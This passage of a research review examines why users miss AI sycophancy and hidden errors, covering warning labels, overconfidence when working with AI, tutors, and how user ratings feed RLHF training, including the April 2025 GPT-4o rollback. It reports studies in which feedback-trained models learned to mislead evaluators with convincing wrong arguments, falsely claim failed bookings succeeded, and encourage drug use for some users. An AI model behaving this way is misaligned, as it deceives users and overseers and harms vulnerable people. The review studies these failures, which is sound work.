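These cues don't reveal omissions, because an incomplete answer can be as long, confident and friendly as a complete one. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the sycophantic assistant was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or to suggest considering their point of view. The advice wasn't necessarily false, but a user who was angry with a friend would have had little reason to notice that it left out the friend's side of the story.

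Users can notice an omission when they compare an answer with a fuller one. One student in Bo and colleagues' study observed that the agreeing chatbot "just does what you ask it to do", while the other had suggested ideas the student hadn't thought of. Most people use one assistant at a time and see one answer to each question, so they can rarely make this comparison.

### Do warnings help?

If people miss sycophancy because they aren't looking for it, telling them about it might help. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people. Each person discussed a real conflict from their own life with a sycophantic chatbot, which the researchers had told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Participants saw either a banner above the conversation with one of three messages or no banner.

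- **Basic:** the chatbot is AI, not human.
- **Sycophancy:** the chatbot may agree with users even when they are wrong.
- **Impact:** the same warning, with a statement that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The basic label made no detectable difference. The other two reduced people's trust in the chatbot, how objective they thought it was, and how likely they were to use it again. The effects were small, between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. Even at 0.18, about 57 percent of people who did not see the warning trusted the chatbot more than the average person who did, compared with the 50 percent expected if the warning had no effect.

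However, the warnings did not reliably change people's views of the conflict. People who saw them were about as convinced that they had been in the right as those who did not, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, since the results are consistent with the strongest warning reducing people's belief that they were right by up to 0.2 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work by making people feel understood, which the warnings did not affect. People may also believe that flattery works on others but not on them.

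A 1997 experiment by B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass, described by Requarth, showed that knowing about flattery does not cancel its effect. People played a guessing game while a computer praised their performance. The researchers repeatedly told some of them that the praise had nothing to do with how well they were playing. These people still felt better about themselves and rated the computer as more competent than people who received neutral comments did. Similarly, neither warning the people who wrote with biased suggestions nor telling them about the bias afterwards protected them.

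Every participant in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment used a sycophantic chatbot, so the fact that a warning label lowered their trust does not show that it helped them detect sycophancy. The same label might have lowered trust in a good chatbot just as much. A useful warning has to make people doubt wrong answers more than right ones, because a general drop in trust also leads them to reject right answers. Suppose a user follows 70 percent of an assistant's answers, whether right or wrong, and a warning reduces this to 50 percent. If the assistant is right 90 percent of the time, then out of every 100 answers the user will avoid two more wrong ones but reject 18 more right ones.

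Warnings have worked better against open persuasion. In two studies with final samples of 1,992 and 1,216 people, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings given before a conversation with an AI that tried to change the person's attitude or belief. The warnings reduced the AI's influence by about 46 percent. A likely reason is that people already want to resist someone who argues against their views, and a warning gives them a reason to, whereas a sycophantic assistant argues for what they already think. These studies measured how far people changed their minds, not whether they noticed anything wrong with the AI's arguments.

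Training people to ask better questions may help in a different way, by improving the answers they get. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people with little experience of chatbots to rank items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, discuss the ranking with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then revise it. The more wrong items people started with, the more wrong items the assistant recommended. The flaw was hard to see because the errors in the advice were often ones the user had already made.

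Halfway through, everyone watched a short video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing prompts, while the other learned to avoid sycophantic answers, for example by leaving their own assumptions out of the question and asking for criticism. After the sycophancy training, the odds that the assistant would repeat a user's wrong item in the same position were about a quarter of what they would otherwise have been. But the assistant repeated just as many wrong items overall, and the final rankings were no more accurate. Koyuturk and colleagues did not measure whether the training made people better at noticing bad advice. Since both groups had heard about sycophancy, they also could not isolate the effect of hearing about it.

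## Does working with an AI assistant distort people's view of their own results?

Someone who misses an error in an assistant's answer may notice it later from how their work turns out. A student who fails an exam after a month of practice with a chatbot has a reason to doubt the chatbot. But people can catch errors this way only if they judge their own results accurately. If working with an assistant makes people overrate their results, they will overrate the assistant too.

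### What people think they know

Before chatbots were common, psychologists studied a similar question, whether searching the internet changes people's estimates of their own knowledge. In nine experiments published in 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil had some participants look up explanations online, for questions such as how a zipper works, while others did not search. Everyone then rated how well they could explain the answers to questions on unrelated topics, and the searchers gave themselves higher ratings.

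According to the paper's summary, quoted by the Information Literacy blog (2015), the effect remained when both groups spent the same time and saw the same content, and even when the search turned up nothing. It did not come from general overconfidence. Searchers also expected their brains to be more active while they answered, which suggests that they thought the knowledge was in their heads, not just easy to find.

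Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, found the same effect in four further experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than did people who read the same explanations without searching. So something about searching must add to the effect beyond reading a good explanation.

### How well the task went

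Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT's help, sending it at least one message per problem. Participants rated their confidence in each answer, and at the end they estimated how many they had got right.

People who used ChatGPT got 13.0 problems right on average but thought they had got 16.5. An earlier sample of 3,543 people who did the same problems without AI averaged 9.5. ChatGPT therefore seems to have raised scores by more than three points, and people overestimated their scores by about the same amount. A statistical model suggested that people with AI overestimated themselves more than the earlier sample had.

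However, the earlier sample came from a different study. In a second experiment with 452 people, Fernandes and colleagues included their own group without AI and told everyone they would earn extra money for accurate estimates.

| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People without AI overestimated their scores just as much. The two groups were also about equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, the average person was more confident in the right one about 62 percent of the time with AI and 61 percent without, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The experiment shows that people misjudge their results when they use AI, but it doesn't show that AI makes their judgment worse.

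On average, people who used ChatGPT scored 3.6 points higher than those who did not, and their estimates of their own scores were 3.5 points higher. A developer who had only the estimates would have measured the average benefit almost exactly.

This may be because people expected about that much help and happened to be right. In the first experiment, participants predicted that they would get 16.0 right with ChatGPT, and their estimate afterwards was only half a point higher. They also thought that ChatGPT alone would have got about 18 right, but it averaged 13.7 over 100 attempts. If people's estimates mostly reflect what they expect of the assistant, the estimates will not fall when the assistant gets worse.

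People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was about 0.2 in both experiments, so technical understanding accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in overestimates. These people thought they had done better than others, but their scores were no higher. Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy only by self-report, and only in the people who used AI. The result could therefore come from people who rate themselves highly at everything, with or without an assistant.

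Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested what happens when the assistant is worse than people expect. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the model, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong.

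In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for people who could consult it. The third experiment also measured confidence, and it gave half of its 812 participants a financial incentive to be accurate. They gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Condition | Declined to answer (%) | Answered correctly (%) | Average confidence (0–100) |
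|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment for accuracy | 17 | 28 | 29.6 |
| AI, no payment for accuracy | 1 | 10 | 75.9 |
| No AI, payment for accuracy | 21 | 33 | 37.7 |
| AI, payment for accuracy | 2 | 17 | 73.5 |

Without AI or payment, people's average confidence was close to their accuracy. With AI, they were 66 points overconfident. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer correct, so some of them must have abandoned answers they could have got right. Under the payment rule, people with AI would have lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without it.

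The effect also occurred when people had not asked for advice. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and when people were not paid for accuracy, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 35 percent to 1 percent.

These were trick questions, and it is reasonable to be confident in an answer from a source that is usually right. Some stronger models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually good. But the experiments show that confidence can rise sharply while accuracy falls, which would hide a decline in an assistant's quality from its users.

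People can also misjudge how much time an assistant saves them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24 percent. Afterwards they thought it had reduced their time by 20 percent, but AI had actually increased it by 19 percent.

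METR later ran a follow-up with newer tools and reported in early 2026 that AI was probably speeding developers up by then. It considered its estimates unreliable, partly because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The original slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools. The programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is still informative, because they worked on familiar projects and could have timed themselves.

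### What practice has taught them

A student can be right that an assistant helped them finish their homework but wrong that they learned from it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a field experiment on this with about 1,000 high-school students. Some practised mathematics with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version designed to tutor them, and some without AI.

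Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better than the group without AI during practice, but 17 percent worse on a later exam that everyone took without help. Students with the tutoring version did about as well on the exam as the group without AI. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, students who used AI, even high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning.

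PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that most students with the ordinary chatbot asked it for the answer. The chatbot was right only 51 percent of the time, and students copied its mistakes onto their practice sheets. Some of the harm may therefore have come from studying wrong solutions rather than from skipping the work. Many students seem to have noticed neither that the chatbot was often wrong nor that they were not learning.

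*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between performance with and without help in a study of fake news. The study followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items by themselves.

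Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points during the conversations, but accuracy on the new items was about 15 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline came from fake items, on which accuracy fell by about 26 points.

Rani and colleagues also asked whether the AI had taught people to identify false information. Based on the written answers, they classified 18 of the 67 people as sceptical at first but later convinced that it had. One of the 18 first complained that the AI cited no sources, then said four weeks later that it had taught them to compare several sources.

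MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* says these 18 people felt they were improving while their performance declined. That may be true, but the decline is an average for all 67 participants. Rani and colleagues do not report it separately for the 18, some of whom may have improved. They also classified participants loosely, since their paper quotes one person as an example of two different groups.

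It is also uncertain whether the chatbot caused the decline, because no comparison group judged the news without AI for a month. Boredom or harder items in the last session could have had the same effect.

### Borrowed fluency or lost struggle?

These mistakes have two common explanations. One is borrowed fluency, where the assistant makes the work go smoothly and the user takes this as a sign of their own ability. The other is that the assistant removes the struggle that normally signals a hard task. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes the second process, in which instant, fluent answers weaken the feeling of difficulty that would prompt people to check their work, especially in novices.

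The two explanations lead to different predictions. Borrowed fluency could make people overconfident even about things the assistant has not helped them with. Losing the struggle should make them overconfident only about work the assistant did for them, because they will still run into difficulty with everything else.

The internet experiments support a form of borrowing, because searchers became more confident about topics they had not looked up. They may have mistaken access to information for knowledge rather than borrowed fluency, since a search that turns up nothing is unlikely to feel smooth.

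The results from the high-school students and the fake-news study fit the loss-of-struggle explanation better. A student who copies a solution never finds out that they could not have produced it. One participant in the fake-news study said they had been "fairly passive" because the chatbot had checked the sources for them. But neither study isolated the effect of struggle on self-assessment. The tutoring chatbot, which made students do more of the work, prevented the harm to their exam results, but those results measure what students learned rather than how well they judged their learning.

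Neither explanation easily accounts for the results on the law-school problems. People without AI had to struggle with every problem and had no fluent assistant to borrow from, yet they overestimated their scores just as much.

A simpler possibility is that people expect AI to help and judge their results accordingly. In Fernandes and colleagues' first experiment, participants gave similar estimates before and after the test, and the programmers' estimate of the time saved hardly changed after they had done the work. Fernandes and colleagues also cite experiments in which people overestimated the benefit of a sham AI system. Expectation could also explain the confidence of Marcoccia and colleagues' participants. They rated their confidence in an answer that often came from the AI, so they may not have been confused about their own ability.

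The best remedy depends on which explanation is right. If people expect too much of the assistant, telling them how accurate it is should lower their confidence, much as it reduced reliance on a bad adviser in Bhattacharya and colleagues' experiment. If the problem is that the assistant spares them the struggle of doing the work, they need to try some of it alone, because learning that an assistant is highly accurate would not tell a student whether they could pass an exam without it.

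### What corrects the distortion

Paying people to be accurate has had mixed results. Fernandes and colleagues offered participants a bonus for accurate estimates, but participants still overestimated their scores by nearly four points. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, paying for right answers made people consult the AI less often and get more answers right. It also made them decline slightly more questions in the later experiments, where every question came with a reminder of the payment. But in the experiment that measured confidence, payment had no clear effect on how confident people with AI were, and they were less overconfident mainly because they got more answers right.

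Another approach is to show people how they have been using the assistant. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment in which 704 UK adults practised arithmetic with fractions.

1. The participant solves ten practice problems and sees the correct solution after each one. Most participants can ask an AI assistant for help, but it gives a complete answer only on request.
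2. After each problem, some participants receive metacognitive feedback, a short message in three parts. It describes how they used the assistant, explains what this meant for their own practice, and suggests something to notice about their understanding on the next problem. It does not say how much help to ask for.
3. Some participants earn fewer points for a correct answer if they asked for more help. Some get both the feedback and this reward scheme, and some get neither.
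4. Everyone predicts how many of six new problems they will solve, then tries them without AI.

People who received feedback asked for the complete answer on about 12 percent of the problems, compared with about 16 percent for other people who had the assistant. They also scored 66 percent on the six-question final test, compared with 60 percent for the others. The reward scheme made people use the assistant less overall, but it did not significantly reduce requests for complete answers or improve test scores.

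The feedback seems to have worked mainly by making people less likely to ask for one answer after another. About the same share of people asked for at least one complete answer with or without feedback. But after asking for one, people without feedback asked for the next answer too 70 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for people with feedback.

Both main results are borderline. Maier and colleagues had predicted the direction of the effects and used one-sided tests, which gave p-values of 0.026 and 0.030. With the usual two-sided tests, both would have been just above the 0.05 threshold. People who got the feedback did no better than the group that had practised without AI, which scored 65 percent, so at best the feedback prevented some harm from using the assistant. That harm may have been small, because people who had the assistant without feedback or rewards scored 62 percent,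 not significantly lower than the group without AI.

Maier and colleagues found that the feedback made no significant difference to how accurately people predicted their test scores, or to how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the feedback improved control without detectably improving monitoring. People handed over less of the work, perhaps because a message had just told them what they were doing, and this may have been enough to help them learn.

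The experiment was an imperfect test of whether having people do more of the work themselves improves self-assessment. Most people asked for few complete answers even without feedback, so the feedback could only slightly increase the work they did themselves. Everyone also saw the correct solution after every problem, which already gave them good evidence of how well they were doing. People who copy an assistant's answers and never see a solution might benefit more. Feedback about how people use an assistant also does not tell them whether its answers are right. Maier and colleagues had checked that their assistant's arithmetic was reliable, so their experiment could not show whether feedback helps people notice an assistant's mistakes.

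Changing how the assistant responds can also leave more of the work to the user. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* recommends making students wait, for example 30 seconds, before they can see a hint. It reports that even motivated learners relied too heavily on AI when they chose how much help to get, compared with learners for whom the system chose.

In the fake-news study, people whose chatbot had asked guiding questions tended to do better later without help (correlation 0.29), while those whose chatbot had asked them to rate and reflect on their confidence tended to do worse (correlation −0.42). The analysis was exploratory, and the chatbot may have asked about confidence mainly when people were already struggling. Still, the results don't support the idea that asking people how sure they are is enough to make them better judges.

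## What happens when user ratings decide how a model is trained or released?

Users often misjudge both an assistant's answers and the work they do using those answers. Developers use these users' ratings to train models and to choose which versions to release, so the misjudgments can change how an assistant behaves for everyone.

### How a rating becomes a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it to imitate good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

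In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. They can't judge every answer the model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, and a formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

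If two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is 50 percent. If one scores a point higher, the probability that a person prefers it is 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices as closely as possible.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one answer rather than comparing two, but a reward model can still learn from it by predicting how likely an answer is to get a thumbs-up. Han, Chen and colleagues tested this approach at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) by deleting one answer from each pair in a public dataset. The reward model was only about 3 percent less accurate at predicting which of two answers people preferred than one trained on both answers.

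Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also come from the person who asked the question, while a developer's paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes AI researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. This is plausible because a stranger has less reason to prefer an answer that takes the asker's side.

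Ratings influence releases mainly through A/B tests. The developer gives a new version to a small, randomly chosen group of users and compares their ratings and usage with those of people who still have the old version.

### Why hidden errors carry little weight

An error can affect these ratings only if users notice it:

average cost of an error = share of errors noticed × loss of approval when noticed

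If users notice one error in five, and always withhold approval when they do, an error lowers an answer's approval by an average of 20 percentage points instead of 100. The reward model will still score right answers above wrong ones, but by only a fifth of the margin it should. Users see the tone of every answer, so a change in tone has its full effect on ratings.

Suppose an update makes an assistant warmer, which raises its approval by 3 points, but also raises its rate of hard-to-spot errors by 5 percentage points. Suppose also that users catch one in five of the new errors.

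change in ratings = 3 − (5 × 0.2) = +2 points

change in accuracy = −5 points

Users would have to catch 60 percent of the new errors for ratings to stay level. A larger A/B test would only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion. If approval rose from 80 to 82 percent with 10,000 ratings per version, the increase would be more than three times its standard error.

The same ratings could still reveal the problem if users gave reasons for them. If the assistant previously got 5 percent of answers wrong, and users caught one in five of those errors too, complaints about errors would double from 1 to 2 per 100 answers. The average rating doesn't show this increase because other users approve of the warmer tone.

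### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues ran a test of this kind with users of Meta's chatbot, who can put a heart on any answer but do so for only about 0.1 percent of messages. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get hearts. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving these predictions a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. In the A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

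| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts (%) | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety tests (%) | Messages containing "bye" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 1.53 | 11.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | +9.7 | 1.46 | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | +28 | 1.28 | 12.7 | 2.8 |

The 28 percent increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The helpfulness score fell as the weight on hearts rose. Han and colleagues describe the fall as 16 percent, but that percentage means little because the score comes from another reward model and has no natural zero.

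The answers became more cheerful but not longer. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and the model learned to end conversations. Its answers contained about half as many follow-up questions, and the version with the highest weight sometimes included a goodbye in every message, even when the user was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

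They nevertheless suggest using it to help decide which versions to release. The scores it gave ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts once people used those versions. This shows that the developer can predict before release which versions users will like, but it doesn't show that users like the better version.

### Training can make errors harder to see

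The hidden-error example assumes that users keep catching one error in five. But training for approval can also teach a model to make errors that people are less likely to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found this with two small models that are long out of date.

Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer two-option questions about long passages and argue for its choice, and another to write computer programs. They trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One predicted people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other predicted preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

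For 250 questions of each kind, people then judged the answers the models gave before and after training. The 35 evaluators for the passages had three minutes per answer, and the 10 for the programs had ten. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version had produced an answer. Training barely changed how often the answers were correct, but evaluators approved them more often.

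| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | Wrong answers accepted after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the first reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5 percent of all answers after training, which is worse than guessing between the two options. They were trying at least as hard as before, since they used their full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

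Before training, the first model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes contradicted themselves, and the second model's faulty programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. The programs were harder to read and could pass all the evaluators' tests and still be wrong. Training had removed the cues that evaluators relied on without removing the errors. If the same happened in the hidden-error example, and users caught only one new error in ten, ratings would rise by 2.5 points instead of 2.

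Wen and colleagues also trained models using the correctness of answers as the reward. Those models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong, so the problem came from the imperfect reward, not from reinforcement learning in general. But the evaluators worked under time limits and might have caught more errors with more time or better tools. The sample of ten programmers was also small.

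Some failures leave no cue for the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users who wanted to book tickets. The booking tool always failed, but the users couldn't see this and tended to rate the model down if it told them. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of travelling. Real customers would find out only after rating the conversation.

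In simulated therapy conversations, the same method taught the model to encourage harmful behaviour such as drug use, because some simulated users rewarded it. This happened even when only 2 percent of users did so. The model kept giving the other 98 percent appropriate advice, so a developer looking at average ratings would see nothing wrong. Williams and colleagues also found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem.

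The researchers acknowledge that their simulated feedback does not represent real users in every setting. The descriptions of the vulnerable users also included hints that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, which probably made them easier to identify than real vulnerable people would be.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it a few days later because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the user feedback had probably made the problem worse, because users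 sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who try out each model by hand, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

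*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), cites employees who said that people in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and employees set up a channel on the company's internal messaging system to discuss its sycophancy.

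When favourable numbers conflicted with its testers' impressions, OpenAI decided to launch, which it now says was the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account of the same name, considers this the company's biggest mistake. Lambert finds the decision understandable, because researchers work by improving measurable scores and see it as risky to rely on a feeling that something is wrong.

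OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. When one user jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

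Both the favourable A/B test and the complaints could have reflected users' real opinions. An A/B test measures the average response, while complaints come only from people unhappy enough to speak up. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. If one in 1,000 of them had complained, there would have been 500,000 complaints, even if most users preferred the update. Once the update was public, people could also share examples, while each person in the A/B test probably saw only their own conversations.

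OpenAI's first statement also said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Flattery may well be pleasant at first and annoying later, but that can't be the whole explanation, because people complained as soon as the update came out.

The episode is evidence that people can notice sycophancy, at least when it is extreme. Some experts sensed a problem before the release, and many users identified it within two days, while the automated tests had missed it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, so the milder problem had probably existed for about a month without prompting a rollback.

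Praise from users can also be a sign that something is wrong with a model. In March, Altman and other leaders received delighted emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them. These emails were one of the first signs of a problem. A system that counted only complaints would have missed them, and rewarding the model for praise would have encouraged the behaviour that prompted them.

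The A/B result also fits the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, where people rated sycophantic answers about 9 to 15 percent higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. In two of the three experiments, sycophantic answers also made people 13 percent more likely to say they would return with similar questions. Yet when participants wrote to the person they were in conflict with, 50 percent of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the others.

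These experiments may exaggerate how much people prefer sycophancy to balanced advice. In the live-chat experiment, Cheng and colleagues told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Neither was neutral, so the gap in ratings may partly reflect dislike of a chatbot that always found fault.

### Satisfaction and learning with AI tutors

Developers of AI tutors also rely on what users say they like. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) looked at ten recent papers that tested AI teaching systems with real students. Nine relied on satisfaction surveys and students' own reports of how much they had learned. These measures have the same weakness as student evaluations of teaching.

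Kobler and colleagues analysed 500 conversations between university students and AI assistants. They used another AI model to score each student's messages for learning orientation, from just asking for the answer (low) to exploring how something works (high). Students mainly sought answers in 92 percent of conversations with an unrestricted assistant, compared with 66.5 percent of conversations with tools designed to support learning. But conversations with the unrestricted assistant scored slightly higher for engagement, so a developer who judged by engagement would have preferred it.

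Kobler and colleagues tested whether satisfaction reflects how students use an assistant, using another dataset in which students learning to write in English rated ChatGPT's responses. Across 100 dialogues, the correlation between satisfaction and learning orientation was −0.02. Satisfaction was also weakly related to the other measures of use, with no correlation stronger than 0.12 in either direction.

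Kobler and colleagues' term for this result, "satisfaction-effectiveness inversion", goes further than the evidence. A correlation near zero suggests that satisfaction is a poor guide to how students use an assistant, not that satisfied students learn less. With only 100 dialogues, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.22 to 0.18. They measured students' behaviour rather than their learning, and asking for answers is not always a bad sign. A tool for practising past exam questions had the lowest score for learning orientation, although students were using it as intended. The high-school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues is better evidence that AI can harm learning without students realising it, because those students took an exam.

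Training an AI tutor on student satisfaction could still make it worse. In one biochemistry course, students resisted guidance about twice as much from a tutor that insisted on asking questions as from one that gave answers when pressed. Students used the stricter tutor later in the semester, when they may have been more tired or hurried. But if resistance leads to lower ratings, training on ratings would teach a tutor to hand over answers.

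### What ratings catch

Ratings are most useful for problems users can see. A benchmark that checks only the final answer to a math problem gives full marks to a solution that is rude or impossible to follow, but a user will notice both faults. Users also know what they are trying to do, so they can tell when a correct answer is useless to them. OpenAI says real-world use helps it find subtle problems, such as changes in tone, that its tests do not anticipate.

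Negative ratings are probably more informative than positive ones. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Lambert also thinks people click thumbs-down out of frustration, but wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. Among new users of Meta's chatbot, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of thumbs-down ratings on the first day was associated with 7 percent lower odds of still using it in the second week. This suggests a thumbs-down reflects dissatisfaction, though people may also leave an assistant that gives correct but unwelcome advice.

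Users will also often know that a request was harmless when the assistant refuses it as dangerous. In Meta's experiment, giving hearts a small weight reduced needless refusals in tests from 14.9 to 13.8 percent, although Han and colleagues do not say whether this could be due to chance. But the model that predicted hearts also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely reward an assistant for refusing. Ratings can therefore show a developer where users encounter refusals, but someone still has to check which ones were needless.

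### Combining ratings with other measures

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would let problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. OpenAI also planned to put more weight on long-term satisfaction. This might reduce flattery that people tire of, but it won't reveal errors users never discover.

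If a developer combines approval and accuracy into one weighted score and launches any update that raises it, a gain in approval can outweigh a loss of accuracy. In the hidden-error example, approval rises by 2 points and accuracy falls by 5, so the score still rises if approval has more than about 71 percent of the weight. If the developer instead sets a minimum for accuracy, no gain in approval can make up for falling below it.

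Meta's experiment used a weighted total, and Han and colleagues limited the damage by trying different weights for predicted hearts and judging the smaller one a good balance. They suggest that future training could reward predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness. They recommend using predicted hearts in release decisions only alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety. Such checks protect users only from the problems they measure, and OpenAI's checks had not measured sycophancy.

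Commercial pressure can also lead a company to prioritise user approval again. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and, according to experts, safer for people in distress. Some users complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. By October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT had told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by year's end.

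## When deployed assistants did get worse, who noticed?

Within two days, users noticed that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, which OpenAI's own tests had missed. Other assistants have also got worse after release, or seemed to. In a few cases the developer later published what had gone wrong and when, so we can compare users' complaints with the faults. Most of these accounts come from Anthropic, which develops Claude, and all of them cover only faults that somebody eventually found.

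### The dispute over GPT-4

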